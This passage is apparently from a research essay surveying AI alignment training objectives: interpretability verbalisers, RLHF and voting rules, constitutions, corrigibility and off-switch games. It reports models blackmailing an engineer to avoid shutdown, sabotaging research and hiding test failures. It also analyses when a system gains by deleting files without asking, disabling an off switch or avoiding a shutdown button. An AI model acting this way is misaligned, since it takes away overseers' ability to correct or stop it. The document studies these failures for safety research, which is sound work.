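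The loss offers little protection against false details because most details hardly affect the reconstruction. Dingeto took a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction clearly worse. The 2% is a lower bound, since the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be present. Still, masking the content words ruined the reconstruction and paraphrasing did not, so the score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

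Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the same weakness by comparing whole explanations. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor matched an activation to its own explanation rather than to another activation's. When the alternative was a fluent copy of the explanation with one claim falsified, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance. The test treated the NLA's own explanation as true, so any false claims in it would have pulled the result towards 50%. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough to identify an activation, and that a false description can pass that test.

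A 2026 replication on Qwen2.5-7B shows how much depends on the warm start. The researchers used Anthropic's code with a fifth as many documents and changed only the summaries. In one version, every summary ended by demanding that Carthage be destroyed. RL removed this sentence within 100 of its 780 steps, presumably because it used up space without helping the reconstructor. In another version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement in its summaries false.

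| Warm start | Variance explained after warm start | Variance explained after RL | Claims rated true after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False summaries | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, though hardly anything it wrote was true. RL also made the ordinary NLA less truthful than it was after the warm start, when 21% of its claims were true. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, still explained 0.67 of the variance.

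The replication used one small, dated model, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful. About 64% of its claims about themes were true, as were 28% of those about named entities and 24% about details. It explained less of the variance (0.61), so a higher reconstruction score did not mean more truthful text. The truth in an NLA's explanations seems to come largely from the summaries it starts with and the abilities of the model that writes them.

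### Answering questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a language model that takes in activations together with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles to minimise

L = −log p(answer | question, activations),

so a false answer raises the loss directly. They used about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the model under study had instructions to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate, and the questions were about its behaviour. The second kind asked yes-or-no questions about labelled texts, such as whether a statement was true. The third asked the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones that had produced the activations, which any text can supply. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took 10 GPU-hours.

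The oracles could answer some questions very different from those in their training. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but would not output it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that did not use activations did better than the oracle.

An oracle can also get the right answer by recovering the text from the activations and inferring the answer from it, as any reader could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports, and then showed the models only a name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, against 5% for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These results show that oracles can recover information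 that is absent from the text, but not reliably. Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little basis for doing so.

The questions that matter most for alignment rarely have known answers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The method compares the scores the oracle gives to the two words and averages over both orders of the options, in case the oracle favours the later one. The oracle can't be trained on this question because no one can supply the right answers, so its answer depends on generalising from other questions.

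A direct question can also suggest an answer to the oracle. Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message in English, and its NLA explanations showed a fixation on the user being a Russian speaker. Those explanations led researchers to faulty training data. The researchers would not have known to ask an oracle about Russian, and if they had, its "yes" might have been only a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question changed the scores of their own oracles by up to ten percentage points.

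Better questions improve activation oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, replacing the old questions with these raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. They also reduced errors by asking each question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agreed. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time, while answers shared by at least eight of ten samples were right 94.3% of the time. Only 19.4% of items had an answer with that much agreement.

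### Predicting the text that follows

Bauer and colleagues know the answers to their questions because they can read what the model wrote next. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, make prediction the main objective. Their tool has an encoder that reads a model's activations for 16 tokens and passes on only 16 concepts per token, out of 32,768. A decoder, which is a copy of the model with a few trainable weights added, then predicts the next 16 tokens from these concepts. The loss is

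L = −Σ_t log p(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1}, E(a)),

where s_t is the t-th token to be predicted and E(a) is the list of concepts. Afterwards, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions. The encoder never sees the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions, and a person can inspect the concepts behind any answer.

In this first stage, the tokens come from web pages, not the model under study, so strictly speaking the loss rewards predicting documents. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the model's own predictions, which is closer to the stated aim, but the results were slightly worse.

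In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for a prime number it didn't know, such as the 9,950th, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up some clever trick. The decoder was much more likely than the model to reveal the hint, but anyone who read the prompt would have seen the hint too, so the test doesn't show that the decoder is better than a careful reader. The decoder did best when it received the activations directly instead of a list of concepts, but then nobody can check which concepts an answer came from.

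Being able to check a surprising answer is valuable. Llama usually cites the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of a strongly active concept mentioned legal or formal contexts. The same description also covered full stops and references to future events, so the match is weaker evidence than the count makes it seem.

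The concepts' interpretability scores rose with more training data but levelled off at around 100 million tokens, and the scores of SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. SAEs trained to match a model's outputs levelled off in the same way. Huang and colleagues suspect that prediction is too easy an objective because a tool can satisfy it without learning finer concepts.

### What each objective leaves unrewarded

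Suppose a coding model tells its user that the parser works while its activations represent that the parser is broken. Everything in the activation counts towards the reconstruction loss, but only in proportion to the variance it accounts for. If the representation of the lie accounts for 0.5% of the variance, a verbaliser that never mentions it loses at most 0.5 percentage points of variance explained, when the best NLAs already leave 20% unexplained. A verbaliser that does mention the lie gains nothing from describing it accurately if a false phrase would lead to the same reconstruction.

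An oracle's loss rewards the truth, but only on questions with known answers. Researchers can ask the oracle whether the model believes its report, but they have to hope that training on plain true and false statements generalizes to that question. Prediction needs no labels, and anyone can check the result against what happened. However, it rewards the tool for detecting the lie only if the lie affects the text that follows. If the model would write the same report whether or not it believed the parser worked, a predictor can ignore that belief without increasing its loss.

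Researchers have proposed several ways to fill these gaps. Denamganaï suggests training NLAs on pairs of true and false accounts, with a loss such as

max(0, γ − s(true) + s(false)),

where s is the score that an account receives given the explanation, and γ is the margin by which the true account should win. This rewards the details that reconstruction ignores, but someone must first know which account is true, so the NLA would depend on labels much as an oracle does. Dingeto would instead train the model under study to keep chosen facts easy for a probe to read. In a model with 160 million parameters, a probe could then read those facts reliably, but a new verbaliser stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time. Developers would also have to choose the facts in advance.

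Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest training one verbaliser on several objectives at once, including predicting what happens when researchers replace part of a model's activations. Huang and colleagues propose rewarding an assistant for finding neurons whose removal changes a given behaviour but not others. These seem the most promising additions, because researchers can use experiments to get true answers about the inside of a model when no labels exist. Evidence that objectives help each other is still limited. Oracles that started from an NLA did better than oracles without this preparation, but starting with training to predict the preceding tokens, which is simpler and takes less compute, was often about as good.

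### Training on ratings of interpretability

If developers want explanations that people can understand, they could also optimise for that directly. One proposal is to have a language model rate an SAE's features and to add the rating, Q, to the usual loss:

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁ − γQ,

where γ sets the weight of the rating. Q would reward features that are simple, easy to describe and effective for steering. The hope is to combine the clear meaning of a probe with an SAE's ability to find concepts that nobody has labelled. The proposal leaves open how to turn ratings into updates for the SAE. Ratings are also expensive, so developers might train the SAE in the ordinary way and use them only at the end.

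Training against a rating of explanations risks producing ones that merely read well. One such rating is the automated interpretability score, which SAEBench computes from a judge's predictions on 14 passages. Ten of the passages are random, so for a rare feature, a judge that always predicted that the feature would not fire would score about 71%. A feature can score highly most easily by firing on a single word, so optimising the rating could replace a broad concept with a list of words.

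Dingeto ran a similar experiment on an NLA, rewarding the verbaliser for claims the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The verbaliser had merged and repackaged its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

Rating features from text alone is a problem for alignment because the judge sees only the passages, and "the parser works" reads the same whether or not the model believes it. A feature that fired only when the model was lying would look erratic to the judge and get a low rating, so training on the rating would discourage the SAE from learning it.

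## Training objectives that describe the conduct wanted

A test suite can't measure whether a coding model explained a bug well or was right to refuse a request, so developers need another source of reward for such conduct. They can learn what good conduct is from people's preferences or write it down as principles. A more radical proposal is to train for a single disposition, the willingness to accept correction.

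### Learning from preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Most developers link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is

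P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

The reward model's loss for each comparison is −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ is the other one.

Suppose users ask a coding model to fix a bug, and 60% of raters prefer a bare fix while 40% prefer a fix with an explanation. The reward model's loss is lowest when the sigmoid of the difference in scores is 0.6, so the bare fix scores about 0.41 higher, which is ln(0.6/0.4). A policy that only maximises reward then writes a bare fix every time, even though 40% of raters prefer an explanation. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. It would happen even with a 51% to 49% split, where the scores differ by only 0.04.

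A KL penalty softens the collapse. The best policy under the penalty is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

If the reference model writes each kind of fix half the time, the trained model writes bare fixes 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. If the reference model already writes bare fixes 90% of the time, β = 1 raises this to 93%. The mix therefore depends on the strength of the penalty and how often the reference model writes each kind of fix, neither of which comes from the raters. Xiao and colleagues propose maximising the average of r(y) − log π(y) instead. The second term rewards variety, and the optimal policy is π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)), which gives a 60/40 mix regardless of the reference model. On two small models, an adapted version of this objective reduced the divergence between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41% compared with standard RLHF.

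Matching the raters' proportions is not obviously better than serving the majority. If the model picks a style at random in a 60/40 mix, users get the style they prefer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if every fix is bare. Asking users which style they want would serve all of them. And if 40% of raters preferred reports that left out a failed test, a model that matched them would leave it out 40% of the time. The Bradley-Terry loss treats differences in taste and raters' mistakes the same way. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) partly remedies this by estimating a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where raters might be judging by different standards. In chatbots, the method significantly reduced the success of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

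Developers may not need comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers labelled good or bad. Their objective draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. With r now meaning log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) and z₀ the reference point, a good answer has value λ_D σ(β(r − z₀)) and a bad one λ_U σ(β(z₀ − r)), where the two λs set how much each kind of label counts. On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single loss is best in every setting. Prospect theory comes from experiments with monetary gambles, however, and KTO's success does not show that people value a chatbot's answers the same way. Raters who disagree about explanations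 will also disagree about which fixes to label good.

### Counting preferences as votes

When raters disagree, a reward model acts as a voting rule, whether or not its developers chose one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score if developers know every pairwise preference and the reward model can give any answer any score. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. At the minimum of the loss, the Borda score of answer y equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z. This average rises with r(y), so answers with higher Borda scores must have higher rewards.

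Borda scores are sensitive to near-copies. Suppose the raters also see a second explained fix, slightly worse than the first. Everyone prefers the first explained fix to the second, and 60% still prefer the bare fix to either. The bare fix wins 60% of its comparisons. The first explained fix wins 40% of the time against the bare fix and every time against its near-copy, for an average of 70%. It now gets the highest reward, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many answers that differ only in wording, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours, but developers must then decide how to measure closeness.

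Real reward models also can't score every answer independently, because the same weights produce all the scores. Researchers have proved that a reward model linear in fixed features can rank answer A above answer B even when every rater prefers B. This can happen when ranking that pair wrongly lets the model fit the other comparisons better.

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) want developers to choose the voting rule openly. They want that choice to draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In one version, a jury ranks the same set of answers, a stated rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate an answer, and the rule combines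 those predictions.

Different rules for combining raters' judgments can give different results. In one example, 23 voters rank three options, and three standard rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Rules also differ in how easily a rater can manipulate them. Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, the rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. The median would be 6 either way. Arrow's theorem shows that any rule for combining rankings of three or more options either violates one of a few basic properties or makes one voter a dictator, so social choice theory can't simply supply the right rule.

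Changing the rule does not necessarily help the minority either. Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward model and looks for the policy whose answers do best in comparisons against any rival policy. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, this policy mixes the three. In the original 60/40 case, though, it always writes a bare fix, because the majority prefers that to the only alternative.

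A vote between two fixes also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from a fix with no explanation, while the other 40% are beginners who lose 5 because they can't use it without one. The average effect of choosing that fix is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4, yet it still wins the vote 60 to 40. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains why more data may not solve this. If one person compared the same two answers many times, the consistency of their choices would show how strong their preference is. Data that mix a single comparison from each of many unidentified people don't show this.

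Halpern and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with η measuring how reliably they choose the answer they prefer. When η is large, any rule that uses one comparison per person can fall short of the best average utility by a factor of about η/2. Nash learning's worst case matches this limit, while maximising a learned reward can fall short by a factor of at least about η. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population, so developers could avoid much of the problem by collecting a second comparison from each person.

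### Whether preferences are the right target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target even for a system with one user. People construct their preferences from their values and their situation, so a preference expressed in one context may not carry over to another. Preferences also change, and an assistant rewarded for satisfying them might do so by changing them.

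One option is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution because it handles preferences that rest on factual mistakes. But the approach gives an assistant no guidance when someone's values change for other reasons, such as adopting a new way of life, since neither set of values is better informed.

They propose aligning each system with standards suited to its role. For example, a good general-purpose assistant admits when it is unsure what the user wants, helps with hard decisions without taking them over, and refuses to harm others. They argue that RLHF often works this way already. Developers usually ask raters which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which one they would enjoy, so the raters' choices are evidence about a standard. This resolves one difficulty with the 60/40 split. If a rater is asked which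 report is more honest and chooses the one that hid a failed test, the rater has made a mistake that developers have no reason to reproduce.

But people also disagree about what makes a good assistant, and someone has to settle the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate it, arguing that people with different values could still agree on how a system should behave in a particular role. That seems plausible for a coding model, although if they failed to agree, they would have to go back to voting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people know how to weigh the considerations, such as correctness against length in maths homework. Much of a coding model's work is like this, so their criticism applies less to bug fixes than to an assistant that advises someone for years.

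### Writing the principles down

Several AI companies now publish standards for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution describes the values and character it wants its Claude models to have. OpenAI's Model Spec also sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. Companies must turn such standards into a number before a training program can optimise for them.

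Constitutional AI, an early method from Anthropic, gets one by having a language model apply the principles. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model first writes an answer and then revises it several times, each time to fit a principle drawn from the list. The final version becomes a training example. In the next stage, a model reads a request, some principles and two answers, A and B, and gives a probability p that A is better. The reward model then minimises

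−p log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(B) − r(A)).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a model in place of the raters. If p is 0.6, the difference in rewards is again 0.41, but the 0.6 now reflects a model's uncertainty about how the principles apply. Disagreement among people now arises when the principles are drafted. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating each principle as a voter that ranks the answers, and combining the rankings by a stated rule.

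Rubrics turn principles into more specific checks. A grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum R = Σ w_k c_k, where c_k is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not. A rubric for the coding model might give 5 points if the tests pass, 3 if the report discloses any shortcuts or unfinished work, and 2 if the report is easy to read. A model that memorises the test inputs and hides this would score 7, even if the grader notices the concealment, while a model that clearly admits it couldn't solve the problem would score 5. Developers could fix this by giving no points to a report that fails the disclosure criterion, but they would first have to notice that the rubric favours the dishonest report. The *Rubric Dropout* experiments showed that optimising a rubric score can also lower quality on a better measure.

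The advantage of written principles is that people can inspect them. If a model conceals a shortcut, its developers can check whether the principles allowed this, whether two of them conflicted, or whether the grader misapplied a clear one. With thousands of pairwise choices, they would have trouble working out which of these had happened. But clear principles do not ensure good grading. When Anthropic used the preference model from its RLHF training to select examples of good conduct under temptation, the examples worked even less well than those chosen by a language model with written instructions. The researchers think the preference model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in that setting.

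### Training with reasons or demonstrations

That result comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these dilemmas, a model acting on its own has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations and measured its average rate of misconduct across three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

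| Training data | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| The model resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The model resists and reasons about its ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

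In the second and third sets, the model makes the right choice every time, so the difference in results must come from how it responded. To get the better responses, the researchers added an instruction to think carefully, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed it before training on those responses. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Training may also have taught the model to act as if the instruction were still there.

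The advice conversations are stronger evidence that the training generalised, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant section of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of its conduct. By contrast, Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations similar to those in the tests. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Developers who looked only at the blackmail test would have overestimated what that training achieved.

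Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. A large, carefully built set reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from conversations with the same information. In separate runs, the benefits lasted through later RL on tasks that reward harmless conduct. However, the models had not fully adopted the character, since they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

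All of this fine-tuning minimised the usual −log p on the next token, so the principles entered only through the text. This fits Turner's view that choosing an objective makes sense only together with the data and the starting model. Relying on the text also limits what the method can do. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that it would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in tasks that encourage it. For example, a coding model could be trained on many texts about honesty and then go through RL that gives full marks for tables of memorised answers. Nobody outside Anthropic has tested these methods on its models, and the three tests cover only a few kinds of misconduct.

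### Corrigibility as the only goal

Under a constitution, a model has to balance many values, and an error in any of them could be serious if the model resisted correction. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (CAST; Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training for one overriding objective, to empower designated people, the principals, to guide, correct and control the system. Developers would reward conduct such as accepting shutdown or giving up power. A corrigible coding model would tell its principal about a memorised table because people can't correct a fault they don't know about. In assistance games, by comparison, an AI defers because it is unsure what people want.

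Harms argues in *0. CAST* that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. An AI that also wants to cure diseases has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't cure anything once it is off. If corrigibility is its only goal, it works on cures because its principals ask it to, and it has no separate reason to resist them. Harms also thinks small errors in training would be easier to survive with this goal. A mostly corrigible system might report its own faults and help people fix them, whereas one with slightly wrong values might defend those values.

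Harms has since found a serious flaw in the formula he had proposed for corrigibility. It defined a person's power as how much better things go by some set of values when the person acts on those values than when they act on others. In simplified form, the AI maximises

E[v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))],

where v and v′ are possible human values drawn at random and f(p, q) is the outcome the AI brings about when a person has values p but acts as if they had values q. Suppose people want either a red world or a blue one, with equal probability. They value the colour they want at 1, the other colour at 0 and a ruined world at −10. An obedient AI produces whatever colour the person's action asks for. When v and v′ differ, the expression is 1 − 0 = 1, and when they are the same it is 0, so the average is 0.5. Now consider an AI that obeys people who act against their real values but ruins the world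 when they act on them. When v and v′ differ, the expression is 1 − (−10) = 11, and the average is 5.5. The formula gives this AI the higher score, and people usually do act on their real values.

Deleting the subtracted term removes the incentive, so the obedient AI scores 1 and the ruinous one −4.5. But when instructions are ambiguous, an AI maximising the new formula might gather power for whatever purposes people typically have. Harms now recommends discarding the formula, but he still supports the strategy, which does not depend on that definition. Developers would have to train for corrigibility from examples and judgement instead. None of the researchers who read his work had spotted the error in the original formula.

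Harms has also accepted two criticisms of his hope that developers could correct a near miss step by step. First, fixing a small fault in behaviour may require a large change to the network, which could make the system less corrigible. Second, developers who fix each visible symptom may still leave faults that show no symptoms. He thinks developers could use a good theory of how minds work to decide what else to look for, but nobody has one yet. In *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, Harms defends CAST as the most plausible way to build superintelligent AI without losing control of it. Gillen, another alignment researcher, doubts that attempting CAST would make such a system behave better on an early try.

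There is little evidence to settle the argument. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, essentially no experiments had followed the proposal. Anthropic's results provide indirect evidence: training on documents that taught a whole constitution made blackmail less common, including blackmail to avoid shutdown. So at current levels of capability, giving a model a mixture of values does not always override its willingness to accept correction. Harms is worried about much more capable systems, which those tests can't represent.

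CAST has another drawback even if it works. A perfectly corrigible model with no values of its own would help a malicious principal write malware. Its principals can tell it to refuse such requests from other users, but that doesn't protect people from the principals themselves.

### What each objective assumes about people

These objectives all rely on someone's judgement, but they differ in whose judgement it is and how much can go wrong if that judgement is poor.

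| Objective | Who supplies the signal | What they must get right | A failure in the coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry preferences | Many raters | Their choices reflect a shared standard, apart from random errors | It drops explanations that 40% of users want |
| KTO | People who label single answers | Their labels mean the same thing, and their sense of gain and loss fits the assumed curve | It learns from "good" labels that mean different things |
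| An explicit voting rule | A jury or a representative sample | They report sincerely, and people accept the rule | A rater exaggerates to shift the average |
| A constitution or rubric | A few authors and a grader | The authors foresee conflicts, and the grader applies the text as intended | It trades disclosure for a passing test |
| Corrigibility | The designated principals | They have good intentions and notice what needs correcting | It obeys a principal who wants malware |

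Preference methods spread influence widely, but raters often have to judge work they can't fully check. A constitution needs fewer people, and they can take their time, but their mistakes affect every answer. Corrigibility requires the least foresight, because the principals can change their minds later, but it requires the most trust in them. The best choice therefore depends partly on which people a developer has reason to trust. For a coding model, I would use written standards for honesty and disclosure, because a majority preference for a misleading report should carry no weight there. I would use individual users' preferences for matters such as how much to explain.

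## Training objectives that limit or hedge the pursuit of reward

Developers use preferences, written principles and corrigibility to describe good conduct better. Some researchers assume that the stated reward will still be wrong, so they change how the system pursues it. A system might treat its reward as uncertain and consult people, stay close to behaviour that people already trust, or plan only as far as an overseer can follow. It might also make predictions without pursuing any reward.

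### Uncertainty about what people want

An assistance game models a person and an AI system that act in the same environment and share a reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the environment, a_H and a_R are the person's and the system's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, so the system infers it from the person's behaviour and maximises the expected reward under its current beliefs about θ. Under RLHF, a false report that raters like earns full reward, but in an assistance game the system gains nothing by pleasing the person with one, because the reward depends on what the person wants and not on how they rate the result.

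*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game to work out when a system would let people switch it off. For example, a coding model might be considering whether to delete a directory that looks unused. It believes the deletion has a 0.6 probability of being worth +1 to the user and a 0.4 probability of being worth −2, because other software may still need the files. Deleting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 on average, and dropping the idea is worth 0. If the model proposes the deletion and waits, a well-informed user will allow it only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 on average. A model that maximises value for the user therefore leaves the decision to the user.

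In general, the incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0},

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person allows an action exactly when it helps, Δ is never negative. It is positive whenever the system thinks that the action could turn out either way. The reason is that the person's choice is free information, which can't make a rational decision worse on average. A switch that went off at random would provide no such information. If it let the action through with probability p, waiting would be worth p · E[U], which is never more than the better of acting and stopping.

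People make mistakes, though, and the incentive is fragile when the system is confident. The table adds a user who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time.

| Chance that the deletion is good | Delete at once | Ask a user who never errs | Ask a user who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.845 |

At 60% confidence, asking is still clearly best. At 95%, the model does slightly better by deleting the files without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. When the system's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

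Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π′ is how quickly the person's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and C is the event that the person overrules the system's best guess. The first term grows with the system's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad ones. The second is what overruling would cost if it happened at random. As the system learns more, σ² shrinks, and so does its reason to defer to a fallible person. That is appropriate if its confidence is justified, but people most need an off switch when it is not.

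Developers can't solve this by making the system permanently unsure. In simulations, the system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the system worse at choosing what to propose, especially when more actions were available.

The person may also lack information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a system can then have an incentive to disable its off switch even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, if the coding model has read logs that the user can't see, and they show that nothing uses the directory, the user will sensibly refuse a deletion that looks worth −0.2. Given the logs, the deletion is worth +1, so the model does better by deleting the directory without asking. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game system accepts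 shutdown under four conditions. Two of them are that the system has information about what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. Few deployed systems would meet either condition reliably.

### When the truth is missing from the hypotheses

All of these results assume that the system's list of possible rewards includes the true one. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for an assistance game. In the paper's example, a system can carry out a plan or choose a safe alternative worth 1. The plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50. One system in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the value as 2 + 52θ.

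The faulty system is still uncertain about θ and learns about it from the human's orders. But it values the plan at either 2 or 54, and since both are above 1, no order can change its decision. The human loses 50 in the 5% of cases where the code is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever orders the human gives. Adding a shutdown option worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty system assigns carrying on a value of at least 2.

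Hard-coding the system to obey shutdown orders helps. The human can order the safe alternative and then shut the system down if it disobeys, for an average of 0.9. However, if the faulty system can find a way to avoid the shutdown button, it does so. Developers could compensate the system for being shut down by giving it the reward it would otherwise have expected. Carey shows that one version of this fails if avoiding the button brings even a trivial benefit, such as being able to use the button's hardware for something else.

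Carey argues that a shutdown button should depend on as little correct code as possible, because it is meant for cases in which every other safeguard has failed. In an assistance game, it depends on the whole reward model. One partial remedy is to include more considerations in that model than the system seems to need. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) reports that a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes extra, irrelevant considerations obeys more. For example, a coding system whose reward model covered speed and correctness but not privacy might treat an order to protect privacy as a mistake. But adding considerations requires more computation, and Carey points out that exact reasoning over every possible value function is intractable.

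### Assistance games on a larger scale

For years, researchers tried assistance games only on toy problems, usually with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in which an assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Both players get +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

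An assistant trained with a standard RL algorithm learned to do almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong, and the shared reward also depended on the person's moves, so it was hard to determine which of the assistant's actions had helped. AssistanceZero uses a network to predict the finished house and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions in a separate search to choose the assistant's actions.

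When working with a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built about 3% and saved four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, it removed the others.

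To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people build. They made one by combining planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. An error in this model could lead the assistant to misread its user. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a system should infer from an action depends on the person's whole way of acting. In a game with two possible target shapes, for example, placing a block to the side is evidence for one shape only if the person would probably have placed it elsewhere when building the other.

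The Minecraft results are good evidence that an assistant can act well without knowing the goal, but the experiments did not test a misspecified reward, because the training program had the plan of each house and could score every block exactly. In one experiment with the standard algorithm, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

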